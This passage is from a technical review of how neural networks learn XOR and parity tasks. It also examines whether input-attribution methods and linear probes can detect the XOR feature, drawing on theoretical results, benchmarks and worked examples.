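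Glasgow proves a result about training a ReLU network of finite width with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples. In the first phase, the push described above acts until each of the four corners has at least a tenth of the neurons pointing mostly towards it. In the second phase, these neurons outgrow the rest because their input and output weights grow together. The output grows fastest at the corner where it is weakest, which evens out the four.

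| Result | Examples | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, Wei and colleagues | d² are not enough | Rotated corners with random bits; neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer |
| Regularised network, Wei and colleagues | order d | Same data; at least four hidden neurons; lowest point of the weakly penalised loss |
| SGD, Glasgow | d times a power of log d | All inputs ±1; both layers trained; small initial weights; fresh batches larger than d; width at most polynomial in d |

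Her proof does not cover batches of one example or Gaussian inputs. All three results give growth rates with unspecified constants, so they do not imply that, say, 1,000 examples are enough when d is 1,000.

### High accuracy without a trained hidden layer

With few nuisance coordinates, a network can solve the task without changing its hidden layer at all. Suppose there are only two inputs. Draw the hidden weights at random, leave them alone, and set each output weight to +1 if the neuron's w₁ and w₂ have the same sign and to −1 if they differ. As the number of neurons grows, their average output approaches

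½ · E[ min(|w₁x₁|, |w₂x₂|) ] · sign(x₁x₂),

where the average is now over the random weights. This has the right sign in every quadrant. It is circuit A's function, averaged over many different stretchings of the two axes, although hardly any of the neurons lies along a diagonal.

High accuracy alone does not show that the hidden layer has learned anything. An experimenter can check by training only the output weights of the same network and comparing its accuracy with that of the fully trained network. The comparison is most informative when there are many nuisance coordinates and the number of examples is well above d but below d². In that range, the kernel of Wei and colleagues fails, so high accuracy on fresh data is good evidence that the hidden weights have moved towards the relevant inputs.

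Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, examine when the XOR label can be recovered from the activations of a random layer. They pass n examples of noisy cluster data through N random neurons and make a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of examples. An eigenvector of this table assigns a number to each example, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the activations vary along that pattern. Noise produces a continuous range of eigenvalues, while a strong pattern can produce an outlier beyond that range. If an outlier's eigenvector is positive for one class and negative for the other, the signs of its entries give the labels.

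To see when this happens, they expand the activations into a noise term, a linear term and a quadratic term. The linear term contains patterns such as +1 for examples near μ₁, −1 for those near −μ₁ and 0 for the other class. Such a pattern gives opposite values to two clusters that share a label. The quadratic term squares the pattern, so both of those clusters get 1 and the other class gets 0, which is the XOR label.

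The question is whether the quadratic term stands out from the noise. Let r be the distance of each cluster centre from the origin, in standard deviations of the noise along one direction. Cranston and colleagues prove results for four cases, in all of which N grows in proportion to n:

| Case | r² | Number of examples | Hidden weights | Outlier aligned with the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | constant | proportional to d | random | No |
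| Stronger signal | grows like √n | proportional to d | random | Yes |
| Altered weights | constant | proportional to d | random plus one strong direction | Yes |
| More data | constant | proportional to d² | random | Yes |

Each "yes" holds only above a threshold, and only if the activation function has a quadratic component. ReLU has one, but tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about the origin, does not, so none of the three changes helps a tanh network.

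The baseline simulation uses 5,000 examples, 15,000 dimensions and 15,000 ReLU neurons, with r² = 36. The cluster centres are six standard deviations from the origin, so anyone who knew the two relevant directions could classify the examples almost perfectly. Yet the two outlier eigenvectors show only the four clusters in their XOR arrangement, which no straight line can divide by label. When r² rises to 1,225, the fourth eigenvector separates the classes. With tanh neurons and r² = 625, no leading eigenvector does. In the fourth simulation, which has 15,000 examples in 150 dimensions, the classes separate at r² = 6.25 after a projection removes other outliers unrelated to the label.

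Requiring an outlier is stricter than requiring linear separability, because a linear separator trained with labels can also use directions with small variance. The baseline result alone therefore doesn't rule out a supervised readout, but the kernel bound of Wei and colleagues does for their kernel and data.

The third case is meant to represent a trained network. Cranston and colleagues add one strong direction to the random weights, and a label-aligned outlier appears at r² = 36. But in the theorem this direction gives all input coordinates equal weight, and one pair of cluster centres lies along it, so the theorem assumes weights that already favour half of the solution.

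Another experiment uses weights from real training, passing XOR data through the first layer of a 20-layer network after 50 steps of SGD on CIFAR-2, a two-class image task. At the start of training, no leading eigenvector follows the XOR labels, but by step 50 the fourth one matches them almost perfectly, although the network was never trained on XOR. This may depend on where the clusters lie, because a first layer that responds strongly to overall brightness also favours the direction with equal weights on all inputs. Either way, an XOR direction in a network's activations does not prove that the network learned it for an XOR task.

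### A perfect fit before the feature exists

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) show that a network can fit its training set perfectly before it has learned the XOR. They flip a small constant fraction of the labels at random and train the hidden weights of a ReLU network by gradient descent, keeping the output weights fixed. After one step, the network predicts the given label for every training example, including the flipped ones, but its accuracy on new data is close to 50%.

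After that step the network behaves almost like a linear rule. Let s be the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On average, neurons with positive output weights have moved towards s and those with negative output weights away from it. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the two groups together compute something close to s·x.

This fits the training set because the data are very high-dimensional. When x is a training example, s·x contains the term y·‖x‖², which has the sign of that example's label and outweighs all the other terms. The network thus classifies each training example using that example's own noise. For a new input, s·x has no such term, and a linear rule through the origin classifies only half of the XOR clusters correctly.

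In later steps the neurons turn towards the cluster centres. By chance, a neuron with a positive output weight is active for slightly more examples near μ₁ than near −μ₁, or the reverse, and training amplifies this imbalance. The neuron's alignment with the favoured centre grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the alignment of neurons with negative output weights with the same centre grows far more slowly. The network then classifies almost all new data correctly and still reproduces the flipped training labels. In the simulations, the decision boundary follows the clusters by step 15. A smaller step size delays both fitting and generalisation.

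Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking. Some earlier explanations relied on weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training, but Xu and colleagues train without it. Their proof covers only the first √n training steps. It requires a dimension of at least order n²‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the distance of the cluster centres from the origin, and a signal strong enough for that dimension. They note that earlier work with a stronger signal found no such stage of harmful overfitting, so the delay does not always occur in XOR training.

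Two checkpoints from such a run are useful for testing interpretability tools. They have the same architecture and training data, and both reach perfect training accuracy, but only the later one classifies new inputs by the XOR. A tool that gives the same results for both has failed to detect this difference.

### A shortcut wins the race

The network learns the XOR slowly at first because the gradient towards it is proportional to weights that are still tiny. A feature that correlates directly with the label doesn't have this problem. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar use Glasgow's set-up but make the third coordinate, x₃, agree with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the training examples, where λ is between 0 and ½. A smaller λ makes x₃ a stronger shortcut. A network that just outputs x₃ has an accuracy of 1 − λ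 on this data, and is wrong on the minority of examples in which x₃ and the label disagree.

At the start, the push on the third weight is about

a·(½ − λ),

which doesn't depend on how small the weight is. The corresponding push towards the XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. The sign of w₃ soon matches that of the output weight, after which the shortcut grows exponentially and the network's output follows x₃.

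The shortcut then suppresses learning of the XOR. Once the network confidently classifies the majority examples, they have little loss left and contribute little to the gradient, including the part that would strengthen the XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this suppression lasts for the rest of a training run about as long as the network would need to learn the XOR without the shortcut. By the end of the run, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority as d grows. On new inputs where x₃ is unrelated to the label, such a network is about 50% accurate.

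The proof of the second stage requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority must become a vanishing share of the data. With a constant λ the minority eventually pushes back. In a simplified model with a single neuron, the shortcut stops growing when the margin, which measures how confidently the network gives an answer, reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). At that point the majority and the minority pull on the shortcut with equal strength in opposite directions. Both still pull towards the XOR, which then grows at the rate

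2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.09 for λ = 0.01. In this model, the XOR therefore eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed λ, but takes much longer when the shortcut is strong.

The simulations use 100 dimensions and batches of 5,000 examples. In one run with ten neurons and λ = 0.1, the shortcut grew throughout and the XOR remained heavily suppressed. With a weaker shortcut, several neurons learned the XOR around step 500, and runs with 50 neurons eventually classified both groups perfectly. The neurons split into one set for the XOR and another for the shortcut, and the shortcut neurons did not disappear. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof for full networks with constant λ.

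If a tool reports x₃ for one of these networks, it may well be right. The first kind of network contains essentially only x₃, and the second still contains x₃ alongside the XOR, even though all its answers are correct.

### When training gets stuck

Even without a shortcut, small networks often fail, as most of Theiss and colleagues' two-neuron networks did.

A network can stay at 75% accuracy on the four corners if, for example, both hidden neurons have positive output weights and are on only at (+1, +1). The network can classify that corner correctly, but at the other three its output is the output neuron's bias. Two of those corners have the label −1 and one has +1, so the best constant output gives +1 a probability of one third, and the network is wrong at (−1, −1).

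Both hidden neurons are off at (−1, −1), so the error there produces no gradient for their weights. The updates from the other corners move the neurons further from switching on there. For instance, the example at (+1, +1) raises a neuron's two input weights and its bias by equal amounts, which lowers its weighted sum at (−1, −1). As a result, neither neuron ever switches on at that corner. In sigmoid networks, the gradient from (−1, −1) can be extremely small instead of zero, with much the same result.

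Extra neurons help because a single neuron active at the failing corner can be enough to correct it. This is consistent with the better results Sándor and colleagues got by carefully pruning larger networks.

Parity over more inputs is harder to learn. For two-way parity, the push on w₁ is proportional to w₂. For k-way parity, it is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, provided the neurons have suitable biases. With d = 100 inputs and typical weights of 1/√100, that product is 0.1 for two-way parity, 0.01 for three-way and 0.0001 for five-way. By the earlier estimate of sampling noise, the number of examples needed to detect the push grows like dᵏ⁻¹.

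Guo and Barbu's experiments are consistent with this. With no nuisance coordinates and 1,000 examples, they chose 4 hidden neurons for two-way parity, 64 for three-way and 128 for four- and five-way. They then trained networks on the same data from 100 random starts and got clearly different final losses and different accuracy on fresh data. They conclude that the loss has many local minima of unequal quality, although some runs may instead have stopped where the loss is very flat.

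They also counted how many random starts, on average, a network with 20 hidden neurons needs before one fits 3,000 training examples well. This number grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs, and they consider training impractical with hundreds of nuisance coordinates. Widening the network improves the fit to the training data until it is perfect, but performance on fresh data soon stops improving. An experimenter who looks only at the training score can therefore miss that a wide network has failed to find the parity.

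Removing neurons and inputs during training worked better. With 15 inputs, Guo and Barbu started from 1,024 hidden neurons, kept the 128 with the largest normalised output weights, and then dropped the inputs with the smallest weights until only k remained. In most cases, the resulting network outperformed one given only the relevant inputs from the start.

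## What input-attribution methods report on XOR data

An attribution method takes one output of a trained network and gives each input a score for its contribution to that output. On the XOR-of-signs task the scores are easy to check, because only x₁ and x₂ should get credit, not the nuisance coordinates. But the task is hard for these methods, since neither x₁ nor x₂ alone affects the output on average.

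For a linear function with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the obvious scores for the inputs are their contributions, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the requirement that the scores add up to what is being explained "completeness", and points out that the scores need a new definition for non-linear functions. Several definitions exist, and they give different scores on XOR.

### Sharing the credit between two inputs

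Take f = sign(x₁)·sign(x₂) at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in the set S keep their values and random draws replace the others. With independent, symmetric inputs,

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 0, v({1, 2}) = 1.

Only the pair has an effect.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, reveals the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all orders. With two inputs there are two orders, so

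φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = ½·0 + ½·1 = ½,

and φ₂ is also ½. A nuisance coordinate never changes the average and gets 0. The interaction term measures what the pair adds beyond its members:

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 1.

The whole output therefore comes from the interaction between the two inputs, which the Shapley values alone do not show. The additive function ½sign(x₁) + ½sign(x₂) has the same output and the same two Shapley values at (1, 1). According to *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), every family of attribution methods can mask interactions in this way.

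Removing one input at a time gives different scores. If a random value replaces x₁, the average output falls from 1 to 0, so x₁ gets a score of 1. So does x₂, and the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values are negative at some points, such as (1, −1), where both are −½. Over the whole data set the positive and negative values cancel, so a global ranking of the inputs has to average absolute values.

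In three-way parity at (1, 1, 1), each input receives an attribution of ⅓. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 0 if x₃ is unknown and 1 if it is known, so a search for interacting pairs that averages over the other inputs finds none.

### The choice of reference point

Many tools replace a missing input with a fixed reference value instead of random draws. On XOR, this can remove the credit from both inputs. At (1, 1) with the reference (−1, −1), changing either input first lowers the output by 2 and changing the other then raises it by 2, so both Shapley values are 0. With the reference (1, −1), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 2. Averaging over all four corners as references restores ½ and ½.

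The choice of reference matters in practice because zero is a common default. For the textbook XOR with inputs of 0 and 1, a reference of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1). At (1, 0), it assigns the entire score to the first input, although the second matters just as much.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a similar case, the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). This method averages the gradient for each variable along a straight line from a reference point to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the variable. With (0, 0) as the reference, x₁ and x₂ each get ½, while with (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different reference points.

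### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The product of signs is constant within each quadrant, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the axes, where it is undefined. Circuit A, the four-neuron network that outputs ±min(|x₁|, |x₂|), gives the same labels but has a different gradient. Near (2, 1), its output equals x₂, so a small change in x₁ doesn't affect it.

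| Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (2, 1) | Product of signs | Circuit A |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, missing inputs averaged | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Removal of one input, averaged | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both functions output 1 at this point. For circuit A, gradient methods assign x₁ an attribution of zero, although flipping its sign would flip the label. The function has a kink at (1, 1), and software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns ½ for each input.

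*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives scores for x₁ + x₁x₂², again with a reference of zero. Multiplying each input by its gradient counts the interaction term x₁x₂² once for x₁ and twice for x₂, so the scores add up to more than the output. Integrated gradients give one third of the term to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, while Shapley values split it equally.

LIME fits a linear function to the network's outputs at points sampled near the input and uses the coefficients as attribution scores. For the product of signs, these scores depend on how widely the points are sampled. If the points follow a Gaussian centred on (1, 1) with standard deviation 1, both scores are about 0.33. They fall to 0.001 at a standard deviation of 0.25, where almost all points lie in one quadrant, and to 0.006 at 10, where the four quadrants nearly balance.

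### Finding the relevant inputs among ten

In an early benchmark, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018, *Learning to Explain*) tested whether such methods rank the relevant inputs first. They drew ten standard Gaussian inputs for each example and made the probability of label 1 depend on exp(x₁x₂). They then trained a network with three hidden layers, applied six methods to it, and recorded the median rank of the two relevant inputs, x₁ and x₂, for each of 10,000 examples.

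"Learning to Explain" introduces L2X, which trains a second network to choose a fixed number of inputs that together carry as much information as possible about the first network's output. Choosing inputs jointly suits XOR, where only the pair is informative. L2X did best on the XOR data, along with a sampling version of Shapley values and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference activation back through the network. LIME and the two gradient methods did worse.

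Chen and colleagues told L2X how many inputs to choose, which a user would not normally know. They also assumed, based on the error rate, that their network had learned to use only the relevant inputs. But the labels are noisy. If the odds of label 1 are exp(x₁x₂), even a classifier that knows the rule is right only about 63% of the time. A poor rank could therefore reflect a fault in the network as well as in the method.

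*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) tested interpretation methods on XOR, a ring-shaped task, and combinations of the two, with irrelevant inputs added. It concluded that the available methods needed refinement and standard quantitative tests.

### XOR in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turned the task into images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped block figure in fixed positions, and each figure is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The label depends on whether the two signs agree. Fully connected and convolutional networks both reached at least 99.9% accuracy on these images.

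Clark, Wilming and Haufe then compared sixteen attribution methods by how much of the score fell on the two figures and how far the rest was from them. They also tested controls that don't use the network, such as the Laplace filter, which highlights edges in the image. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, this filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on XOR. A score map can therefore match the relevant pixels well without containing information about the network.

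PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the input patterns that go with each neuron's signal, did best on XOR. Clark and colleagues say this is because both figures appear in the same places in every XOR image. Both methods did less well when the figures moved. Their XOR results cover only the fully connected network, because the convolutional one was difficult to train in the software the methods required.

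The correlated backgrounds contain suppressor variables, inputs that are not associated with the label by themselves but help a network cancel noise in other inputs. Clark and colleagues count any importance attributed to suppressors as an error. They consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label or linked to it by construction. The second condition is necessary for XOR because any single pixel of the T or the L is as likely to be bright under one label as under the other, so a test of single pixels would classify the two figures as unimportant too.

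Whether credit to a suppressor is an error depends on what the scores are for. Such credit misleads a doctor who wants to know which brain region is diseased. But if the network uses the background to cancel noise, the credit describes the network correctly.

A more recent comparison makes the disagreement concrete. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d. The network receives

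x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the label is sign(s₁s₂). The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which requires x₃. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 that is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ gets as much credit as x₁. In simulations, LIME, a version of Shapley values and plain gradients all gave x₃ substantial scores.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, takes the coefficients of a local linear fit and computes how strongly each input varies with the fitted output in nearby data. Since d enters x₁ and x₂ with opposite signs, its contributions cancel and x₃ gets a score of zero. This derivation uses covariances from the whole data set, but in a very small neighbourhood the three inputs are almost uncorrelated, and x₃ receives credit again. In simulation, the score for x₃ was close to zero but not exactly zero.

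PatternLocal also clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR images of *XAI-TRIS*, in a comparison of eleven methods that included edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on validation images for which they knew the correct pixels. That makes the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real network has no such images. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the input, with features that are aligned across examples.

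A benchmark's correct answer can depend on the method used to define it. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks with known scores, including one in which a yes-or-no input switches the weight on another input. It defines the correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value. If a benchmark scored the product of signs by removing one input at a time, the correct score at (1, 1) would be 1 for each input, and Shapley values of ½ each would count as wrong.

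### Extracting rules through the hidden layers

Some tools use the hidden layers to produce IF-THEN rules instead of scores. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces one such method, ECLAIRE, and tests it on 1,000 points, each with ten inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The label was the XOR of the first two inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. The network had three hidden layers and was 96.6% accurate.

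ECLAIRE fits decision trees that predict the network's output from each hidden layer's activations, then fits more trees to express the resulting conditions in terms of the inputs. Decision trees split the data on one variable at a time, so they start poorly on XOR, where no split on a single input separates the labels.

| Method | Accuracy of the rules | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| C5.0 tree on the true labels | 52.6% | no usable rules |
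| C5.0 tree on the network's labels | 52.6% | no usable rules |
| DeepRED, through hidden layers | 87.3% | 9,150 |
| REM-D, through hidden layers | 88.4% | 3,337 |
| ECLAIRE, through hidden layers | 91.8% | 87 |

ECLAIRE's rules rarely used any input other than x₁ and x₂, whereas many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D used nuisance coordinates. Still, four rules with two conditions each would describe the task exactly.

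Hidden neurons help partly because they can combine inputs. A threshold on x₁ + x₂ can predict the label better than chance, which a threshold on a single input cannot, so it gives a tree a useful first split. Neurons with random weights also combine inputs, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not run ECLAIRE on an untrained network. The improvement therefore does not show that training produced the useful combinations.

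*xDNN(ASP)* repeats the two-way task with networks that have one hidden layer. It translates each network into a logic program, in which some rules link the inputs to conditions on hidden neurons and others link those conditions to the label. The best programs were 94% accurate, and the networks they were translated from were 95.2% and 96.3% accurate. On one of these network designs, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across five splits of the data, a much wider spread than its developers had found. A decision tree trained directly on the data reached 84.4%, so C5.0's failure is not a limit of decision trees in general. C5.0 may have done worse because it ran with an option that first discards inputs that seem useless.

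In the three-way version, the networks reached 90% to 92%, the best program 83.4% and the direct tree 52.3%. The study measures an input's importance by how often it appears in the program, and x₁ and x₂ ranked highest on the two-way task. The study also mentions, without giving figures, that SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, found the same top inputs.

The rules name hidden neurons, so they may look like a description of the circuit. In the study's worked example, a small tanh network trained on binary XOR, the program outputs 0 when a particular neuron in the first hidden layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746, which happens when the inputs are both 0 or both 1.

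The published activations show that two thresholds on any of the other three neurons in that layer would have worked equally well. The same is true of any tanh neuron with two non-zero weights, because its lowest and highest values come from (0, 0) and (1, 1) if the weights have the same sign, and from (1, 0) and (0, 1) if the signs differ. A rule of the same form would therefore work even on an untrained neuron, so the rule does not show that the network relies on the neuron it uses.

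*xDNN(ASP)* also scores hidden neurons by how often they appear in the rules. Only a few of 128 neurons scored highly in the three-way task, and a network with just ten neurons performed about as well (92.1% against 91.9%). This shows that ten neurons are enough for the task, but not that the larger network relied on its highest-scoring neurons.

### Why input scores cannot locate the feature

Circuits A and C compute the same function, so Shapley values, integrated gradients and local linear fits give them identical scores. However, the XOR is linearly readable from A's hidden layer but not from C's two hidden neurons. Methods such as DeepLIFT, which pass values back through the layers, may score the two circuits differently, but they still assign those scores to the inputs.

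Attribution can distinguish the two hand-built controls because the negative control's output does not depend on x₂. It cannot confirm that a trained network computes the XOR as a separate step, as the positive control does. The two-detector network described alongside those controls gives the same labels as the positive control without that step, so its Shapley values for those labels are also the same.

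Interaction scores have the same limitation. A non-zero score shows that the function is not a sum of separate effects, but it does not identify the XOR. For example, the AND function, which is +1 at (1, 1) and −1 at the other three corners, also has a non-zero interaction, equal to ½ at (1, 1). Even when the function is known to be the XOR, the score is the same for every circuit that computes it.

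In the task with the disturbance d, a network could recover the two signals as x₁ − x₃ and x₂ + x₃ and then multiply them. Another network could compute the same product as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃² without computing either signal. Shapley values and gradients are identical for the two networks, so neither method can determine whether a network computes the signals internally.

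## What linear probes show on networks trained on XOR

Unlike attribution methods, linear probes work directly on a network's hidden layers. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict a chosen feature, here the XOR label. Probes reliably detect XOR in layers that compute it, but they also detect it in untrained layers.

### Probing layer by layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) sets out the usual procedure. The experimenter freezes the trained network, runs it on many inputs and records the activations of each layer. The experimenter then fits a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations and tests it on new inputs. The new inputs are essential because a probe that reads very many activations can fit even random labels.

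No layer can add information about the label, since x₁ and x₂ already determine it. What changes from layer to layer is whether a linear separator can extract it. For circuit A and Gaussian inputs, the results are:

| Where the probe reads | Values for the input (2, −1) | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2, −1 | 62.5% |
| Weighted sums before the ReLU | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 62.5% |
| Neurons after the ReLU | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 100% |
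| Output f | −1 | 100% |

The weighted sums are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear probe on them is still a linear rule on the inputs and cannot compute XOR. After the ReLU, a probe with circuit A's output weights classifies every input correctly. Probes before and after the ReLU, where Alain and Bengio put them, therefore show exactly where the non-linear step occurs.

Probing is worth continuing past the layer where the probe first succeeds. A probe succeeds on the first layer of both hand-built controls. On the next layer, which holds only m and x₃, it falls to chance in the negative control. The output depends only on m and x₃, so this drop shows that the network discards the XOR. Skip connections can hide such a drop, because they carry features to later layers whether or not anything there uses them.

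### Untrained layers also pass

Before training, the four neurons of circuit A might point along (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 would then compute |2x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − 2x₂|, which is positive in two opposite quadrants rotated about 18 degrees from the correct ones. The probe would classify 79.5% of Gaussian inputs correctly, 17 points above the linear baseline, even though the network is untrained.

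With more neurons, the probe has more directions to combine and can correct the tilt. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that a wide enough random layer makes two sets linearly separable with high probability. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for classes with a gap between them and relates the required width to the geometry of the classes. The four corners have such a gap, but on the uniform square and with Gaussian inputs the classes touch along the axes, so a probe on a random layer of finite width may still misclassify some points.

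*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that randomly initialised networks are very likely to compute the ANDs of pairs of yes-or-no features. For inputs of 0 and 1, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND(x₁, x₂), so wherever a probe can accurately read both inputs and their AND, it can also read their XOR.

Random layers can make information much easier for a linear probe to read. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained image network on handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) encoded two numbers as 256 random cosines and passed these through a ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear readout recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

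A probe therefore has to beat a random-network baseline as well as the linear one. The experimenter gives the same architecture fresh random weights, fits the same kind of probe on the same data, and repeats this for several draws of the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this comparison for the language model BERT, and treats the trained model's gain over its randomised versions as the quantity of interest. A comparison with random guessing would also count structure already in the input as the model's own.

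### Width, nuisance coordinates and sample size

If the random network scores 99%, no trained network can score much higher. A useful test therefore needs a low baseline, which nuisance coordinates provide.

Take d inputs, each −1 or +1, and a neuron with a random weight vector of length 1. When d is large, the neuron's output contains the term

(w₁w₂ / √(2π)) · x₁x₂,

which is a small multiple of the XOR label. It contains a similar term for every other pair of inputs, and in a random layer these are just as strong on average. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs: 45 for ten inputs, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. To isolate x₁x₂ the probe has to cancel the others, which takes a number of neurons and a number of examples that both grow like d².

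Redundancy in the input makes the XOR easier to read. If x₁ and x₂ each appear in r input coordinates, a neuron's total weight on each is typically √r times larger, so the x₁x₂ term is r times larger. A linear probe can then read the XOR from a random layer even when there are many nuisance coordinates.

Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, analyse noisy XOR clusters in D dimensions. They compare a trained network of four hidden neurons with a random-features model, which is simply a linear probe on an untrained layer. Let r now be the distance of each cluster centre from the origin, in standard deviations of the noise. The random-features model beats chance only if the smaller of two numbers, the layer's width and the number of training examples, is well above

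D² / r⁴.

For D = 1,000 and r = 3 this is about 12,000, and for r = 1 it is a million. The trained network needs only a number of examples proportional to D, and comes close to the best possible accuracy, 96.7% at r = 3. Refinetti and colleagues do not claim that their result is fully rigorous, but it fits the kernel bound of Wei and colleagues. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) finds the same pattern numerically, with three informative coordinates and 16 training examples per dimension. The trained network's first-layer weights on the uninformative coordinates went to zero.

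An experimenter can lower the baseline, the probe's accuracy on an untrained network, by fitting the probe on fewer examples, without changing the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe an earlier language study by Zhang and Bowman in which this worked. Untrained networks scored almost as well as trained ones on parts of speech when the probe had plenty of data, but clearly worse when it had less.

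### Non-linear probes

Some researchers use probes with a hidden layer, since a network might encode a feature non-linearly. Such a probe is of little use on XOR. Four ReLU neurons are enough for circuit A, so the probe can solve the task from the raw inputs. It will also score close to 100% on any later layer that preserves the two signs in an accessible form. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if a layer loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

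*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on parity, nested brackets and a permutation task. Where its linear probes did badly, it also tested probes with one hidden layer, which recovered nothing more. In one transformer layer, the hidden-layer probe reached 52.5% accuracy and the linear probe 56.0%. The poor result was therefore not due to using only linear probes.

### Control tasks

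Hewitt and Liang proposed a general way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They applied this to parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018, and to an untrained network in its place:

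| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer and on an untrained network have nearly the same accuracy. The probe on ELMo has higher selectivity, which suggests that it relies less on recognising individual words.

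On the four corners, however, control tasks fail. Four inputs can be labelled in only sixteen ways, and in circuit A each corner switches on a different neuron, so a linear probe can produce all sixteen labellings, including every random one. Its selectivity is therefore zero, although the network computes the XOR. The control accuracy is high because of how the layer represents the corners, not because the probe is especially powerful.

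*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with language models. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random labelling.

Continuous inputs create a different difficulty, because a probe can have high selectivity even when the network has contributed nothing. If the square is divided into 10,000 cells and each is given a random label, a non-linear probe with four hidden neurons cannot memorise the labels and scores close to 50% on this control task. The same probe can score 100% on the XOR from the raw inputs, so its selectivity is nearly 50 points. The control task does not reveal the problem because it detects probes that memorise, and XOR is simple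 enough for a probe to compute without memorising.

A control with shuffled labels cannot replace the random-network baseline, because it does not show how accurate a probe can be on an untrained model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted linear probes for a large set of concepts and included a shuffled-label control, whose accuracy stayed at 50%. The median accuracy on the untrained model was still 65.3% in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 80.2% in the hidden units. After training, the median in the residual stream was at least 99.8% at every checkpoint reported.

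### Variables that the network does not need

A linear probe can also succeed on a variable that is irrelevant to the network's task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) showed this in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* with small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where the result is the remainder after division by a fixed number.

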